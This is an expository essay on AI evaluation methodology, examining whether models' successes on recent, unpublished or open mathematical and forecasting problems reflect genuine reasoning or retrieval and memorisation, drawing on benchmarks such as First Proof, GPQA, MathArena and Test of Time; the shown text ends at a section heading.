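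Some problems have no answer for a search to find. In 2026 an AI model produced what Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the first historically significant proof by an AI, using ideas that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. The model couldn't have looked up the proof, because nobody had proved the result. Such successes can be rare even for strong models, though. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on the 68 open conjectures that Epoch AI collected.

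Most recent puzzles fall somewhere between these extremes, and it can be hard to find out where. Irpan (2026) describes how a team of 32 experienced solvers at that year's MIT Mystery Hunt, himself included, got stuck on one step of the puzzle Imaginary Factorizations and had to infer its answer from other parts of the hunt. After the event, when the puzzle was only days or weeks old, people gave it to GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved it in 41 minutes. Is this evidence of generalisation?

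Irpan's account would be excellent evidence if the model had no search tool, or if nobody had posted the solution yet. It would be much weaker if the solution was online and the model could search. The account doesn't settle either point. The 41 minutes don't help much, as a model could spend them reasoning or looking for the solution page. The puzzle's date rules out memorisation, but someone would have to read the model's log to rule out that it found the solution online.

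### Reasoning is not a leak

The premise about reasoning does not belong in the argument. An agent that works out a new puzzle without having seen the answer has generalised. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay on whether language models can reason, similarly defines general reasoning as careful step-by-step thinking applied in novel situations.

A sceptic therefore can't use this premise to show that success on recent puzzles means nothing, because it describes the explanation that the sceptic wants to deny. The success is misleading only if the model looked the answer up rather than reasoning its way to it, so the premise doesn't help the sceptic merely by adding to the ways in which a model can get the answer to a recent problem.

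More charitably, the agent might find a discussion of a similar board and adapt the method, which is partly lookup and partly reasoning. How much credit it deserves depends on how much it had to change, which for a near-duplicate may be a single number. The same essay makes the reasonable point that humans aren't fully general reasoners without tools either, with seven-dimensional noughts and crosses as an example.

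### How much one solved puzzle is worth

The remaining possibility is that the model looked up the answer, and how far this supports the sceptical conclusion is a matter of degree. A likelihood ratio can measure how strongly a success supports the claim that the model generalises. It is the probability of the success if the model generalises, divided by its probability if the model doesn't. A ratio of 1 means the success is no evidence either way.

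These numbers are invented for illustration. Without search, a model that generalises solves a recent puzzle with probability 0.6. A model that doesn't generalise solves it with probability 0.05, perhaps by a lucky guess. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.05 = 12, so one success is fairly strong evidence that the model generalises.

Now give both models search. Let *s* be the probability that the model finds the answer online and uses it, and let *p* be its probability of success without search. If it falls back on its own abilities whenever the search fails, then:

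probability of success = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*

The last column of the table shows how confident an evaluator who started at 50% should be, after one success, that the model generalises.

| Search finds the answer | Generalising model succeeds | Non-generalising model succeeds | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 5% | 12 | 92% |
| 3% of the time | 61.2% | 7.9% | 7.8 | 89% |
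| 25% of the time | 70% | 28.8% | 2.4 | 71% |
| 50% of the time | 80% | 52.5% | 1.5 | 60% |

If search finds the answer 3% of the time, success is somewhat weaker evidence of generalisation, but still good evidence. At 50%, it is very weak evidence. The ratio falls to 1 only if search always finds the answer, so the claim that success is *no* evidence of generalisation requires assuming much more than that the model has a search tool.

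Both the low and the middling rates are realistic for some tests. Han and colleagues found that agents reached copies of the test data for about 3% of questions on three benchmarks, while *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* reports that answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one medical test can be retrieved from the web. But these are established public tests, and the rate for puzzles from last week could be very different.

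A small chance of lookup weakens the evidence most on the hardest puzzles. Suppose a non-generalising model could solve a puzzle only 1% of the time without search. A closed-book success would then have a ratio of 60. With a 3% chance of lookup, the ratio drops to about 15, because most of the non-generalising model's successes now come from search. Making the puzzle even harder could not raise the ratio above about 20, even if the non-generalising model had no chance without search. An evaluator who wants stronger evidence from a single puzzle has to reduce the chance of lookup.

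In this example, by contrast, a failed puzzle has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.95, or about 0.42, whatever the chance of lookup, because neither model fails when it finds the answer. If an agent could search the whole web and still got the domino puzzle wrong, the evaluator has as much reason for doubt as after a closed-book failure.

The calculation assumes that both models are equally good at finding answers, which may be unfair to the permissive side. If the generalising model finds the answer half the time and the other model a tenth of the time, the ratio at the bottom of the table rises from 1.5 to 5.5, because skill at search would then be evidence of wider ability. Whether search skill and wider ability go together has to be tested, and a non-generalising model with an excellent search engine would reverse the effect.

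A larger test helps only if the evaluator knows how often search finds the answer. If it finds half the answers, the generalising model should score about 80% over many puzzles and the non-generalising model about 52.5%, and a hundred puzzles would usually be enough to tell them apart. But an evaluator who doesn't know how often search succeeds can't interpret a score of 80%, because a model that doesn't generalise would get the same score if search found 79% of the answers.

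The argument establishes that, in an open-book test, a recent date alone cannot show that the model worked the answer out, but not that the date is irrelevant or that the success counts for nothing. The sceptics are mostly wrong about recent puzzles if the lookup rate is near 3%, and mostly right if it is well above 50%.

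## The view that what matters is whether the answer can be found

On this third view, whether a problem is new depends on the information available to whoever is solving it. An evaluator who worries that a model will look up the answer can check what the model can access, instead of guessing from the problem's date.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, dates from 1742, and researchers who compiled a set of open problems in autumn 2026 found no proof of it. The domino puzzle was about a month old when the evaluator ran it in October. The conjecture is still the newer problem to a search agent, because the agent can open a thread that settles the puzzle but no page that settles the conjecture. If the evaluator disconnects the web, the puzzle becomes new to the model again.

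Dates keep a supporting role on this view, as evidence about what a model could have in its weights or find by searching.

### Chollet on what a system has already met

The idea is older than search agents. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that developers can make a system skilled at almost any single task by giving it enough training data or enough hand-written rules. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with, how much experience it had and how hard the tasks were to generalise to.

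Chollet also thought a task should be new to both the system and its developers, because developers can build their own knowledge of a task into the system. A developer who had seen many domino puzzles could give an agent a ready-made program for counting coverings. The agent would then solve the September puzzle without having seen it before, but much of the credit would belong to the developer.

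Chollet put a number on how far a task lies from what the system has learned. Slightly simplified, it is:

generalisation difficulty = *K*(solution, given the best solution to the training tasks) / *K*(solution)

*K* is the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task. The ratio is near 0 if the solution to the training tasks already solves the new one, since almost no new code is needed, and it is 1 if training doesn't help.

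Chollet was writing about training, but we can extend the ratio to search by also counting whatever the system can open during the test. If the system can open the forum thread, a tiny program that copies the second post solves the domino puzzle, so the ratio is close to 0. Without the thread, the ratio is higher. Nobody can calculate *K* in practice. It also ignores running time, which is a serious defect here because a very short program can find a proof of any provable theorem by trying every possible proof. The formula is therefore more useful for stating the question than for measuring the answer.

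### GPQA and the limits of a human search

GPQA (Rein and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could find the answers to difficult questions by searching the web. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 multiple-choice questions, which the researchers called "Google-proof". Other experts in the same field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing would give 25%.

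The best GPT-4 system tested in the GPQA paper scored 39%. In November 2025, Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 harder questions, a score that left little room to tell later models apart.

Rein and colleagues measured whether a clever outsider could find or work out the answers to GPQA questions in half an hour. A language model trained on much of the scientific literature is in a very different position. The questions and answers have also been public since 2023, so a high score today could include memorisation. GPQA answers were hard for those outsiders to find at the time, but this doesn't show that they are hard for current models to find.

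### First Proof and the encrypted answers

First Proof, the project that Tao described, withholds the answers from everyone except the people who wrote them. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and nine other mathematicians published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (2026). They had already solved each one, with a proof of roughly five pages or less. They posted encrypted solutions and released the readable versions about a week later, on 13 February.

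During that week anyone could try the questions on any AI system, with unrestricted internet access. An evaluator can leave search on if the answers are not on the web, but leaving it on is rarely safe with dated problems.

Nobody formally graded the first round. When the mathematicians tested GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think without follow-up help, the best answers were correct for two of the ten questions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) reports that, after feedback from experts, the company believed at least five of its proofs were correct.

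*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, stricter round in which the organisers ran every system themselves, with a 24-hour limit, and at least two expert referees read each solution. Systems could still fetch some material from the internet, such as PDFs of papers. First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third round on 14 October.

| Round | Longest human proof | Systems tested | Result |
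|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 5 pages | Open to anyone | No official grades; 2 of 10 correct in the organisers' own tests |
| June 2026 | 8 pages | 4 | 7 of 10 problems solved by at least one system |
| October 2026 | 12 pages | 5 | All 10 solved by at least one system; the best system solved 9 |

The October winner was ProofCouncil, academic software that calls several commercial models many times, at a cost of $1,888. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven problems for $36. A system built on Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, solved none. The rise across the rounds probably reflects rapid progress, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the second and third rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed. In October, for instance, a wrong proof could lose points, while a blank answer scored zero.

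### Answers that were partly public

The paper that launched First Proof says the answers had never appeared on the internet, but comments its authors added after the first round show that this was not quite true.

The first question, from Martin Hairer, asks whether a certain probability measure from quantum field theory keeps the same null sets (sets of probability zero) when shifted by a smooth function. It does not. A note on Hairer's home page had for some time stated this result with a very short sketch of the proof. GPT-5.2 Pro quoted the note and wrongly described it as containing a detailed proof. The model would have received full marks on a yes-or-no test by looking up the answer, but it failed here because First Proof required a proof, which the note did not supply.

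The two questions that the models got right also had close relatives in print:

- Question 9 extends to fourth order a theorem that its author, Joe Kileel, had published with colleagues in 2024 for the third-order case. The best answer came from a run in which the prompt told the model not to search, and its proof differed from Kileel's.
- Question 10 asks for a faster way to solve a large system of equations. The model's method was better than the one its author, Tammy Kolda, had prepared. Kolda then searched for the main idea and found it in an existing paper, which the model had not cited.

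Neither case shows copying. Kolda could not say whether the paper she found was the model's source, and a prompt that discourages search does not stop a model from recalling what it has memorised. But the two successes out of ten were both close to published work, which makes them weaker evidence of reasoning than if they had been far from it.

The organisers checked more carefully in the second round. Before choosing the problems, the contributors tried their candidates on several models, which ruled out two. A model immediately reduced one to a known result, and for the other it found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. Even so, one of the remaining problems was a deliberate variation on a theorem its author, Richard Schwartz, had already published. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof, and several solutions copied his terminology and even his labels without citing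 him.

An answer can be partly findable. A search may turn up the whole solution, the result without a proof, or a proof of something similar. An evaluator has to decide which of these would spoil the test, based on what the test requires.

Secrecy also stops protecting a test once the solutions are published. The organisers published the human solutions to the June problems on 10 June. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) later used the AI solutions to test proof-checking with web search on, and had to block GitHub and the First Proof website so that the models could not read the referees' reports. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a model checked the proofs from a system called Ansatz and passed it on all ten June problems, one of them with only a partial result. Unless those runs took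 place before 10 June, the secrecy of the original test is no evidence that Ansatz worked without the solutions.

### Problems that nobody has solved

An open problem has no known answer, published or private. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 82 such problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, deliberately chosen without regard to age. The oldest is Goldbach's conjecture, and the newest comes from a paper first posted in 2025. Each model received the background, the known progress and up to 12 hours, and had no internet access in the main test. Four of the seven tested models then judged whether each answer, including their own, was a full solution. Averaged across the judges, GPT-6 Astra solved 14.0% of the problems, and no other model solved more than about 7%.

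Li and colleagues also ran one model, Qwen3.8-Max, with and without web access. If the answers cannot be found online, search should add few solutions, and one of the judges counted five solved problems in each condition. Partial results that the judge considered substantial rose from 59 to 68 with search. This roughly fits the idea that search supplied useful background but no answers. However, each condition was run only once, and the two sets of five solved problems were not identical, so the equal counts may be partly luck.

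Answers to open problems are hard to mark. The number of full solutions credited to Astra ranged from 9 to 15 depending on which model was judging, and Li and colleagues say that human experts still need to review them. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, avoid most of this difficulty by using problems whose answers a computer can check. One problem is to find three 10-by-10 Latin squares (grids in which every symbol appears once in each row and column) such that laying any two on top of each other gives every possible pair of symbols exactly once. Nobody knows whether three such squares exist, but a short program can check a proposed set.

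The HorizonMath benchmark has 113 problems, ten of which have known solutions and are used for calibration. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 13 problems, for a score of 11.5%. Seven of these were calibration problems, so only six were new results.

Wang and colleagues argue that the solutions cannot be in any training data because they are unknown. They give too little support for the premise that the solutions are unknown. One of the six new results is an exact formula for an integral from a calculation about spinors, which physicists use to describe electrons. The problem was open in the sense that the paper it came from gave no exact formula. That is much weaker than saying that generations of mathematicians had looked for one, and the same integral could appear in another paper under a different name. The premise is safer for a conjecture as famous as Goldbach's, because a proof would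 be news.

Sets of open problems also go out of date, as the benchmark of Erdős conjectures has begun to do. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and, on 6 October, released results on 372 of them, including full solutions to 63% of those 372. A model that trains on these papers, or can open them, is no longer facing open problems. Li and colleagues recommend that future versions of their benchmark state a cutoff date for the literature search. Evaluators would then have to repeat the search before each new test, which is tedious but takes much less work than writing new problems.

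### Questions about the future

A forecasting question can be even safer, because the answer does not exist yet. If an evaluator asks in December who will win an election in March, the model can search the whole web without finding the result. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe asking questions, waiting for the events and then scoring the forecasts as the gold standard.

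Waiting for events to happen can take months or years, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Researchers therefore often use a *backtest*, in which they choose a past date, try to limit the model to what people knew then, and ask about events that have since happened. The answers are now public, so the test is valid only if the model has no access to them.

Date-limited search does not reliably exclude later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and asked for pages from January to September of that year. The search returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Websites often update a page without changing its date, and an old article may appear next to a sidebar of current headlines.

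Even when pages are dated correctly, search results can reveal later events, because today's search engine selects them. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Wuhan is a city of millions, and few people searching for it in 2018 would have been looking for the institute. Paleka and colleagues can't prove that later events caused this ranking, but it is hard to think of a better explanation.

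The choice of questions can also leak the outcome. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. A researcher running a backtest in 2025 might include the question, since the answer, no, was already known. A "yes" could not have been confirmed until 2026, when the Queen would have turned 100, so a model that infers the test is being run in 2025 can rule it out without any information about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a set that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024 had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting.

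Researchers can reduce these leaks by giving the model an archive saved at the time, or only sources with reliable dates. They also need a ranking method that was not trained on later events, though it may search less well. They should drop any question if one of its possible answers could not yet have been confirmed.

Live questions also leak answers, though to a smaller degree. Many come from prediction markets, where people have already published their estimates, so a model can score well by copying the market's probability. This is fine for someone who just wants a good forecast, but it is a problem for a researcher who wants to claim that the model forecasts as well as people do, since the model may be repeating their estimates.

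### Nobody can prove that an answer is nowhere

The obvious objection to this approach is that an evaluator can show that an answer is public by finding it, but can't show that it isn't. A team of eleven mathematicians, including Hairer himself, missed the note on his home page. Li and colleagues admit that their literature searches may have missed solutions. Epoch AI says that running a benchmark under controlled conditions addresses all its main concerns about announced AI results except contamination.

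Evaluators can't be certain that no solution can be found, but they don't need to be. They need the chance of a leak to be small compared with the chance that the model solves the problem honestly. If an expert searches carefully, then searches again with a strong model, and finds nothing, a leak is much less likely. Publishing the logs also helps, because if someone later finds an old solution, others can check whether the model opened it.

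The remaining doubt matters most when the evidence is a single impressive success. In the earlier example, a 3% chance that the model had looked up the answer kept the likelihood ratio for any solved puzzle, however hard, from going much above 20. Leaks are a much less likely explanation for nine correct proofs out of ten, unless the same leak exposed the whole set.

### The test can expose the questions

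One drawback of searching with a strong model is that the question has to go to the company that runs it. In First Proof's first round, the mathematicians switched off the setting that lets companies train on their conversations. As they read the terms, Google would still keep the conversations for 3 days and OpenAI for 30, and longer in some cases. For the second round, they used only services that promised to keep nothing. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the systems they were about to test, wasn't available on those terms, so they couldn't try the problems on it beforehand.

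The danger is real but easy to exaggerate, because a stored conversation isn't necessarily training data, and a question without its answer reveals much less than a solved problem. The danger is greater when a company has the answers. Abouzaid and colleagues note that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of several hundred unpublished problems, and has access to some of the problems and solutions. Outsiders can't tell how much this affects OpenAI's scores.

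First Proof uses each problem set once and then publishes it. This limits the damage from exposure, but the organisers need ten new research problems every few months, and they estimate that a typical mathematician produces only a few suitable ones a year.

### Do private tests last any longer?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, seem to show that keeping test data secret achieves little. They found that nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they studied had become *saturated*, meaning that the best models score so close together near the top of the scale that the test can't separate them. Private tests were about as saturated as public ones, and they conclude that hiding the test data does not prevent saturation.

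Their measure compares the best model's score with the fifth best:

*R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation = exp(−*R*²)

A saturation value near 1 means that the gap between the best and fifth models' scores is small compared with the noise. The noise is calculated as if a test had only the square root of its number of questions, so that very large tests don't dominate. In an invented test with 400 questions, the saturation is 0.96 if the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 88%, but 0.45 if the fifth scores 80%.

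The finding is a reason to doubt that a private test will go on ranking the best models indefinitely. It is weak evidence about whether secrecy slows saturation, mainly because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If one more or one fewer of those four had been saturated, the saturation rate for private tests would have moved by 25 percentage points. Akhtar and colleagues say that their result rejects the hypothesis that public tests saturate faster, but with only four private tests, the result can only fail to support that hypothesis. They also measured how saturated each test was at one point in time, rather than how fast it became saturated.

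The result is even weaker evidence of whether models had seen the answers. Scores bunch together when answers leak, but also when several models become good at the task, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. They can also bunch together when all the models are bad at it. If the five best models in the invented example scored between 28% and 30%, the formula would give 0.98. ProofCouncil's score of 9 out of 10 in October suggests that First Proof may soon be too easy for the best systems, even though the human solutions were unpublished when ProofCouncil was tested.

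## Does a recent date show that the model has not met the problem?

With search off, a model can only remember an answer or work it out. In February 2025, a new mathematics exam gave people reason to doubt that a recent date reliably rules out memory. If it doesn't, a model that correctly answers a recent problem may have remembered the answer.

### Old versions of new exam questions

*MathArena* tested language models on the first sitting of the 2025 AIME, a mathematics exam, straight after it took place. Each of the exam's two sittings has 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Several small distilled models, which are trained to imitate the written reasoning of a larger model, scored between 25% and 50%. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher, had expected them to score barely above zero, because the smallest had only 1.5 billion weights and a model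 of that size struggles to multiply three-digit numbers. He used OpenAI's search agent Deep Research to look for similar problems online, and it found the first question on Quora, a question-and-answer site.

The exam problem is to find the sum of all number bases *b* above 9 in which the number written "17" divides the number written "97". In base *b* these numbers are *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. The Quora question is when *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7, which is the same problem with this first step already done. Little work remains after that. Since 9*b* + 7 = 9(*b* + 7) − 56, *b* + 7 must also divide 56, which leaves *b* = 21 and *b* = 49, with a sum of 70.

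Papailiopoulos didn't check the whole exam, because he thought he had already found too much for it to be a coincidence. *MathArena* credits him with finding versions of questions 3 and 5 as well. A participant in the discussion that Rute started thought Papailiopoulos had picked three questions at random and found all three.

Finding matches for three out of three questions exaggerates how common matches are. The *MathArena* researchers later searched for all 30 questions from the two sittings and found similar versions of eight, five of them from the first sitting. Three questions picked at random from the 15 in that sitting would all have matches only about 2% of the time. A more likely explanation than chance is that questions 1, 3 and 5 are easy. The AIME gets harder as it goes on, and *MathArena* reports that most of the questions with matches were on the easier side.

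"Similar" also covers a wide range. Question 2 of the second sitting asks which whole numbers *n* make *n* + 2 divide 3(*n* + 3)(*n*² + 9). The page that *MathArena* lists for it is about a different expression, but both problems can be solved by looking at the remainder. A model that had learned this method could answer the exam question correctly, but not by repeating the page's answer.

The matches can't explain all of the small models' success. Over both sittings, a distilled model with 14 billion weights scored 49.2%, or about 15 questions out of 30. Even if it had memorized the answers to all eight matched questions, it must have solved about 31% of the other 22. The 1.5-billion-weight model scored 20%, or six questions, so it could have memorized all of them. But it also scored 11.7% on that year's HMMT competition, where the researchers found a match for only one of the 30 questions.

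Some people replied to Papailiopoulos that models without long written reasoning did much worse on the exam, although they had probably trained on the same web pages. GPT-4o, for example, scored 11.7% on the AIME, below the smallest distilled model. So training on the page is not enough for a model to answer the question.

Another reply was that the leading models had done about as well on the 2025 exam as on the 2024 one. This eases the worry that the models had memorised the 2024 exam, but having seen old versions of the 2025 questions could have raised their 2025 scores to the same level. The 2024 scores are also a poor standard, since *MathArena*'s comparison with human contestants suggests that most of them were 10 to 20 points too high.

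### When solving a near-duplicate is generalisation

Papailiopoulos accepted that solving a problem nearly identical to one in the training data could reasonably be called generalisation. He also thought that training models to reason might be improving their memories as well as their mathematical skills. Others were more dismissive. They thought the model may just be adjusting an answer from an obscure page, so anyone who judges it by the problems it solves will overestimate it.

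Joseph Myers, the olympiad selector, was less worried about this in Rute's discussion. He said that some similarity to known problems is inevitable at the level of the AIME, and that much of problem-solving is spotting similarities to earlier ideas and combining them. This seems right for the remainder trick, which a contestant would also have learned from earlier problems. It is less convincing for the question about bases, because a model that had seen the Quora page would need to change almost nothing.

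Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how far learning from near-duplicates carries over. They wrote new versions of half the questions in a benchmark, trained a model on those versions and then tested it on both halves. The model was Olmo 3, which has 7 billion weights and public training data. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, accuracy on the half they had left alone rose from 66% to about 86%, as much as on the half with reworked versions. But accuracy on a different set of detective puzzles stayed flat. The researchers call this "shallow generalization" because the model improved on unseen questions from the same test but not on a related test.

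The rise on MuSR is large, but the evidence that the learning did not carry over to other tests is weaker. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the detective puzzles, where guessing would give about 24%, so those puzzles may have been too hard to show an improvement. When the researchers repeated this with short programming tasks, the gain carried over, and accuracy on a related programming test rose from 55% to 67%. With logic puzzles, the reworked versions barely helped.

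Spiesberger and colleagues also searched Olmo 3's training data for items that would teach a model how to solve a given test problem. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in a Codeforces test set and for every problem in the set of programming tasks. Some of these items may be later copies of the test problems, so the 76% does not measure how often a new contest problem has an older equivalent. The results do show that an evaluator learns little from a developer's assurance that it filtered out the test. The filters mostly look for matching text, and no single method they tried removed more than 6.5% of the pairs they had found.

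### How olympiad selectors look for known problems

The people who choose problems for the International Mathematical Olympiad should be better placed than anyone to guarantee that a problem is new. According to Myers, the selection committee tries to remove three kinds of problem: those already known from research or an earlier competition, those too close to something known, and those that a known result makes trivial. Identifying the third kind takes judgement, because it depends on how hard the problem would be for someone who didn't know the result. The jury may then reject more of the remaining problems as known.

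Some known problems still get into the olympiad. Myers gives three examples: problem 3 in 2004, problem 6 in 2007 and problem 3 in 2018. Problems 3 and 6 are traditionally the hardest of their day, so a hard problem isn't necessarily new either. The olympiad sets six problems a year, or 90 from 2004 to 2018, so these three are about 3% of the total. The true share could be higher, because Myers offers them only as examples.

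A known problem can pass as new even if nobody copied it. In 1994, Armenia and Australia each submitted one half of what became problem 2. One country asked whether a condition implies a result, the other asked the converse, and the committee combined them. If two people can arrive at the same problem in the same year, they can also do so twenty years apart. An older version of a problem may therefore exist even when its writer is honest about having invented it and the date on it is correct.

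Myers's other olympiad example shows that a solution's resemblance to an old one doesn't prove that the model remembered it. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, solved problem 2 of the 2024 olympiad. A human might have found a useful idea for that problem in problem 4 from 2005, but AlphaProof could not have taken the idea from a published solution because it hadn't trained on past olympiad solutions.

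### Stated cutoffs and what a model knows

If a problem has no older version, its date rules out memorisation as long as the evaluator knows when the model's training data ended. A single stated cutoff describes this rather poorly. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguish the cutoff that a developer reports from the *effective cutoff*, the date of the version of a source that most closely matches the model's knowledge.

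To estimate effective cutoffs, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's *perplexity* on the versions, which is how badly the model predicts the text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

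For some older models, this month matched the copy of Wikipedia in their training data. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model's effective cutoff was in 2019. Cheng and colleagues found two causes:

- Developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and even a recent edition of the archive contains many old pages. More than 80% of the Wikipedia pages in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023.
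- Developers try to delete duplicates, but their software often misses two copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Old versions therefore pile up and outweigh the new one.

The researchers could trace these causes because they had the training data. In *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an account of this work published by Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, Marone says that they tried the same methods on some closed models but could not verify the results.

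An effective cutoff earlier than the stated one does little harm to a test of recent problems, because any problem newer than the stated cutoff is also newer than the effective one. An effective cutoff later than the stated one is more serious, and it occurs in current models. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested models without web access on multiple-choice questions about financial facts from each month, and looked for the month in which accuracy reached its later, lower level. OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 Sol a cutoff of 16 February 2026, but the model's accuracy did not reach that level until June. For GPT-6 Astra, the stated cutoff is 30 April and the measured month is also June. An evaluator who relied on the stated date and gave Sol a problem from March could have been testing its memory.

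The cutoff date can also depend on the subject. Anthropic gives Claude Haiku 5.5 a cutoff of June 2026, and the model's overall accuracy fell to the lower level that month. Its accuracy had fallen to that level by March on questions about market movements, but did not do so until August on questions about the economy and policy.

Anthropic's cutoffs for reliable knowledge and for training data can also differ. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, they are February 2025 and July 2025. The measured month was February, so the reliable-knowledge cutoff is a good guide to what the model knows about finance. An evaluator who wants to rule out memorisation should use the training-data cutoff, because a model can memorise a problem from a month that its training data covers only thinly.

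Asking the model for its training cutoff doesn't help. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about news events. Accuracy for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b dropped at September 2023, although OpenAI had declared a cutoff in mid-2024 and the model answered September 2021 when asked. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped twice, in February 2023 and December 2024, which may reflect separate stages of training. These drops don't measure only knowledge, because developers also train models to decline questions about recent events. Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions about events after its second drop.

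None of these methods can show that a particular forum thread is missing from the training data. But if a model's weights can be downloaded, a thread posted after their release cannot be in that data, because training had already ended. The release date is a less reliable limit for a model available only through a company's service, because the company can change the model after release.

### Two kinds of question from the same papers

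When a model's score doesn't fall on questions dated after its training cutoff, evaluators often take this as a sign that it wasn't relying on memory. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) tested this inference in *Test of Time* by making two kinds of question from the same research papers.

They started with 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on the preprint site arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from some of the papers into questions that have one definite answer and need more than five steps of reasoning. A second model filtered out trivial questions and duplicates, and people then removed 47 of the remaining 1,690, leaving 1,643. Eight models from four developers, with cutoffs ranging from October 2023 to January 2025, answered these questions without web search.

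Accuracy was an average of 2.19 percentage points higher on papers from after the models' cutoffs, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 3.78. It should have been lower if the models had been remembering the papers. Most of the increase came from physics, where all eight models did better on the later papers, by 3.6 points on average. In mathematics the average increase was only 0.8 points, and Llama 3.3 70B did worse by 5.2 points and o3-mini by 3.5.

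The confidence interval is probably too narrow. It treats the eight models' results in two subjects as 16 independent observations, but the models all answered the same questions. If the questions from later papers happened to be easier, most of the models' scores would rise together.

The second kind of question was a fill-in-the-blank exercise. The researchers removed five meaningful terms from a paper's abstract and asked models to supply them. One generated question, for example, asks for the limit of a complicated determinant, while the exercise from the same paper begins by asking for the missing word in "called the ___ Schur process". They did this for 400 of their own papers, and also for the papers behind RealMath, an earlier benchmark of generated questions that had shown no post-cutoff decay. This time the scores fell:

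| Model | Papers | Blanks correct before cutoff | Blanks correct after cutoff | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | New set | 49.7% | 49.0% | −0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | New set | 40.0% | 37.7% | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | New set | 34.2% | 32.7% | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | RealMath | 33.9% | 30.0% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | RealMath | 48.1% | 42.9% | −5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | RealMath | 45.1% | 41.5% | −3.5 |

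The drops on the new set are small. It has about 2,000 blanks, five in each of 400 papers, and if half came from each side of the cutoff, chance alone would often produce a difference of two points. When the researchers scored the same answers by their overlap in wording with the missing terms, one of the three models improved slightly on one measure. The drops on the RealMath papers are more convincing because they are larger and appear for all three models on all three measures.

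The three models that lost between 0.7 and 2.3 points on the new set of blanks had gained between 1.5 and 5.1 points on the generated questions, in both subjects. So the direction of the change depended on how the researchers had turned the papers into questions.

The blanks are an imperfect test of memory, though. In the Schur process example, the missing word is "symplectic", and the phrase "symplectic Schur process" appears two sentences later. A model that had never seen the paper could copy the word from there.

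### Rewriting problems that had shown a drop

Zhang and colleagues then had o4-mini lightly rewrite 400 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where earlier researchers had seen clear drops. A task about finding two numbers in an array that add up to a target became one about finding two weights in a list, and round brackets became square ones. The same algorithm still solved each problem. On the rewritten set, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop after their cutoffs.

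This is better evidence than the comparison between theorems and blanks, because the two versions of each problem are very similar. But it covers only two models. The DeepSeek model with the largest drop on the original problems was no longer available, so nobody knows whether light rewriting would have removed that drop too.

A third experiment, on multiple-choice questions about news from Wikipedia, gave messier results. After rewriting, GPT-3.5 Turbo's drop shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6 and GPT-4o mini's from 7.6 to 5.0, while GPT-4's drop of 1.0 became a rise of 2.8. It makes sense that GPT-4o mini still did worse on later news, because a model can't work out who won an election by reasoning alone. GPT-4's rise on events from after its training is harder to explain. It may have guessed well or got easier questions, but blocking its memory of older news shouldn't have helped it answer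 questions about later events.

### Tracing an answer to a training document

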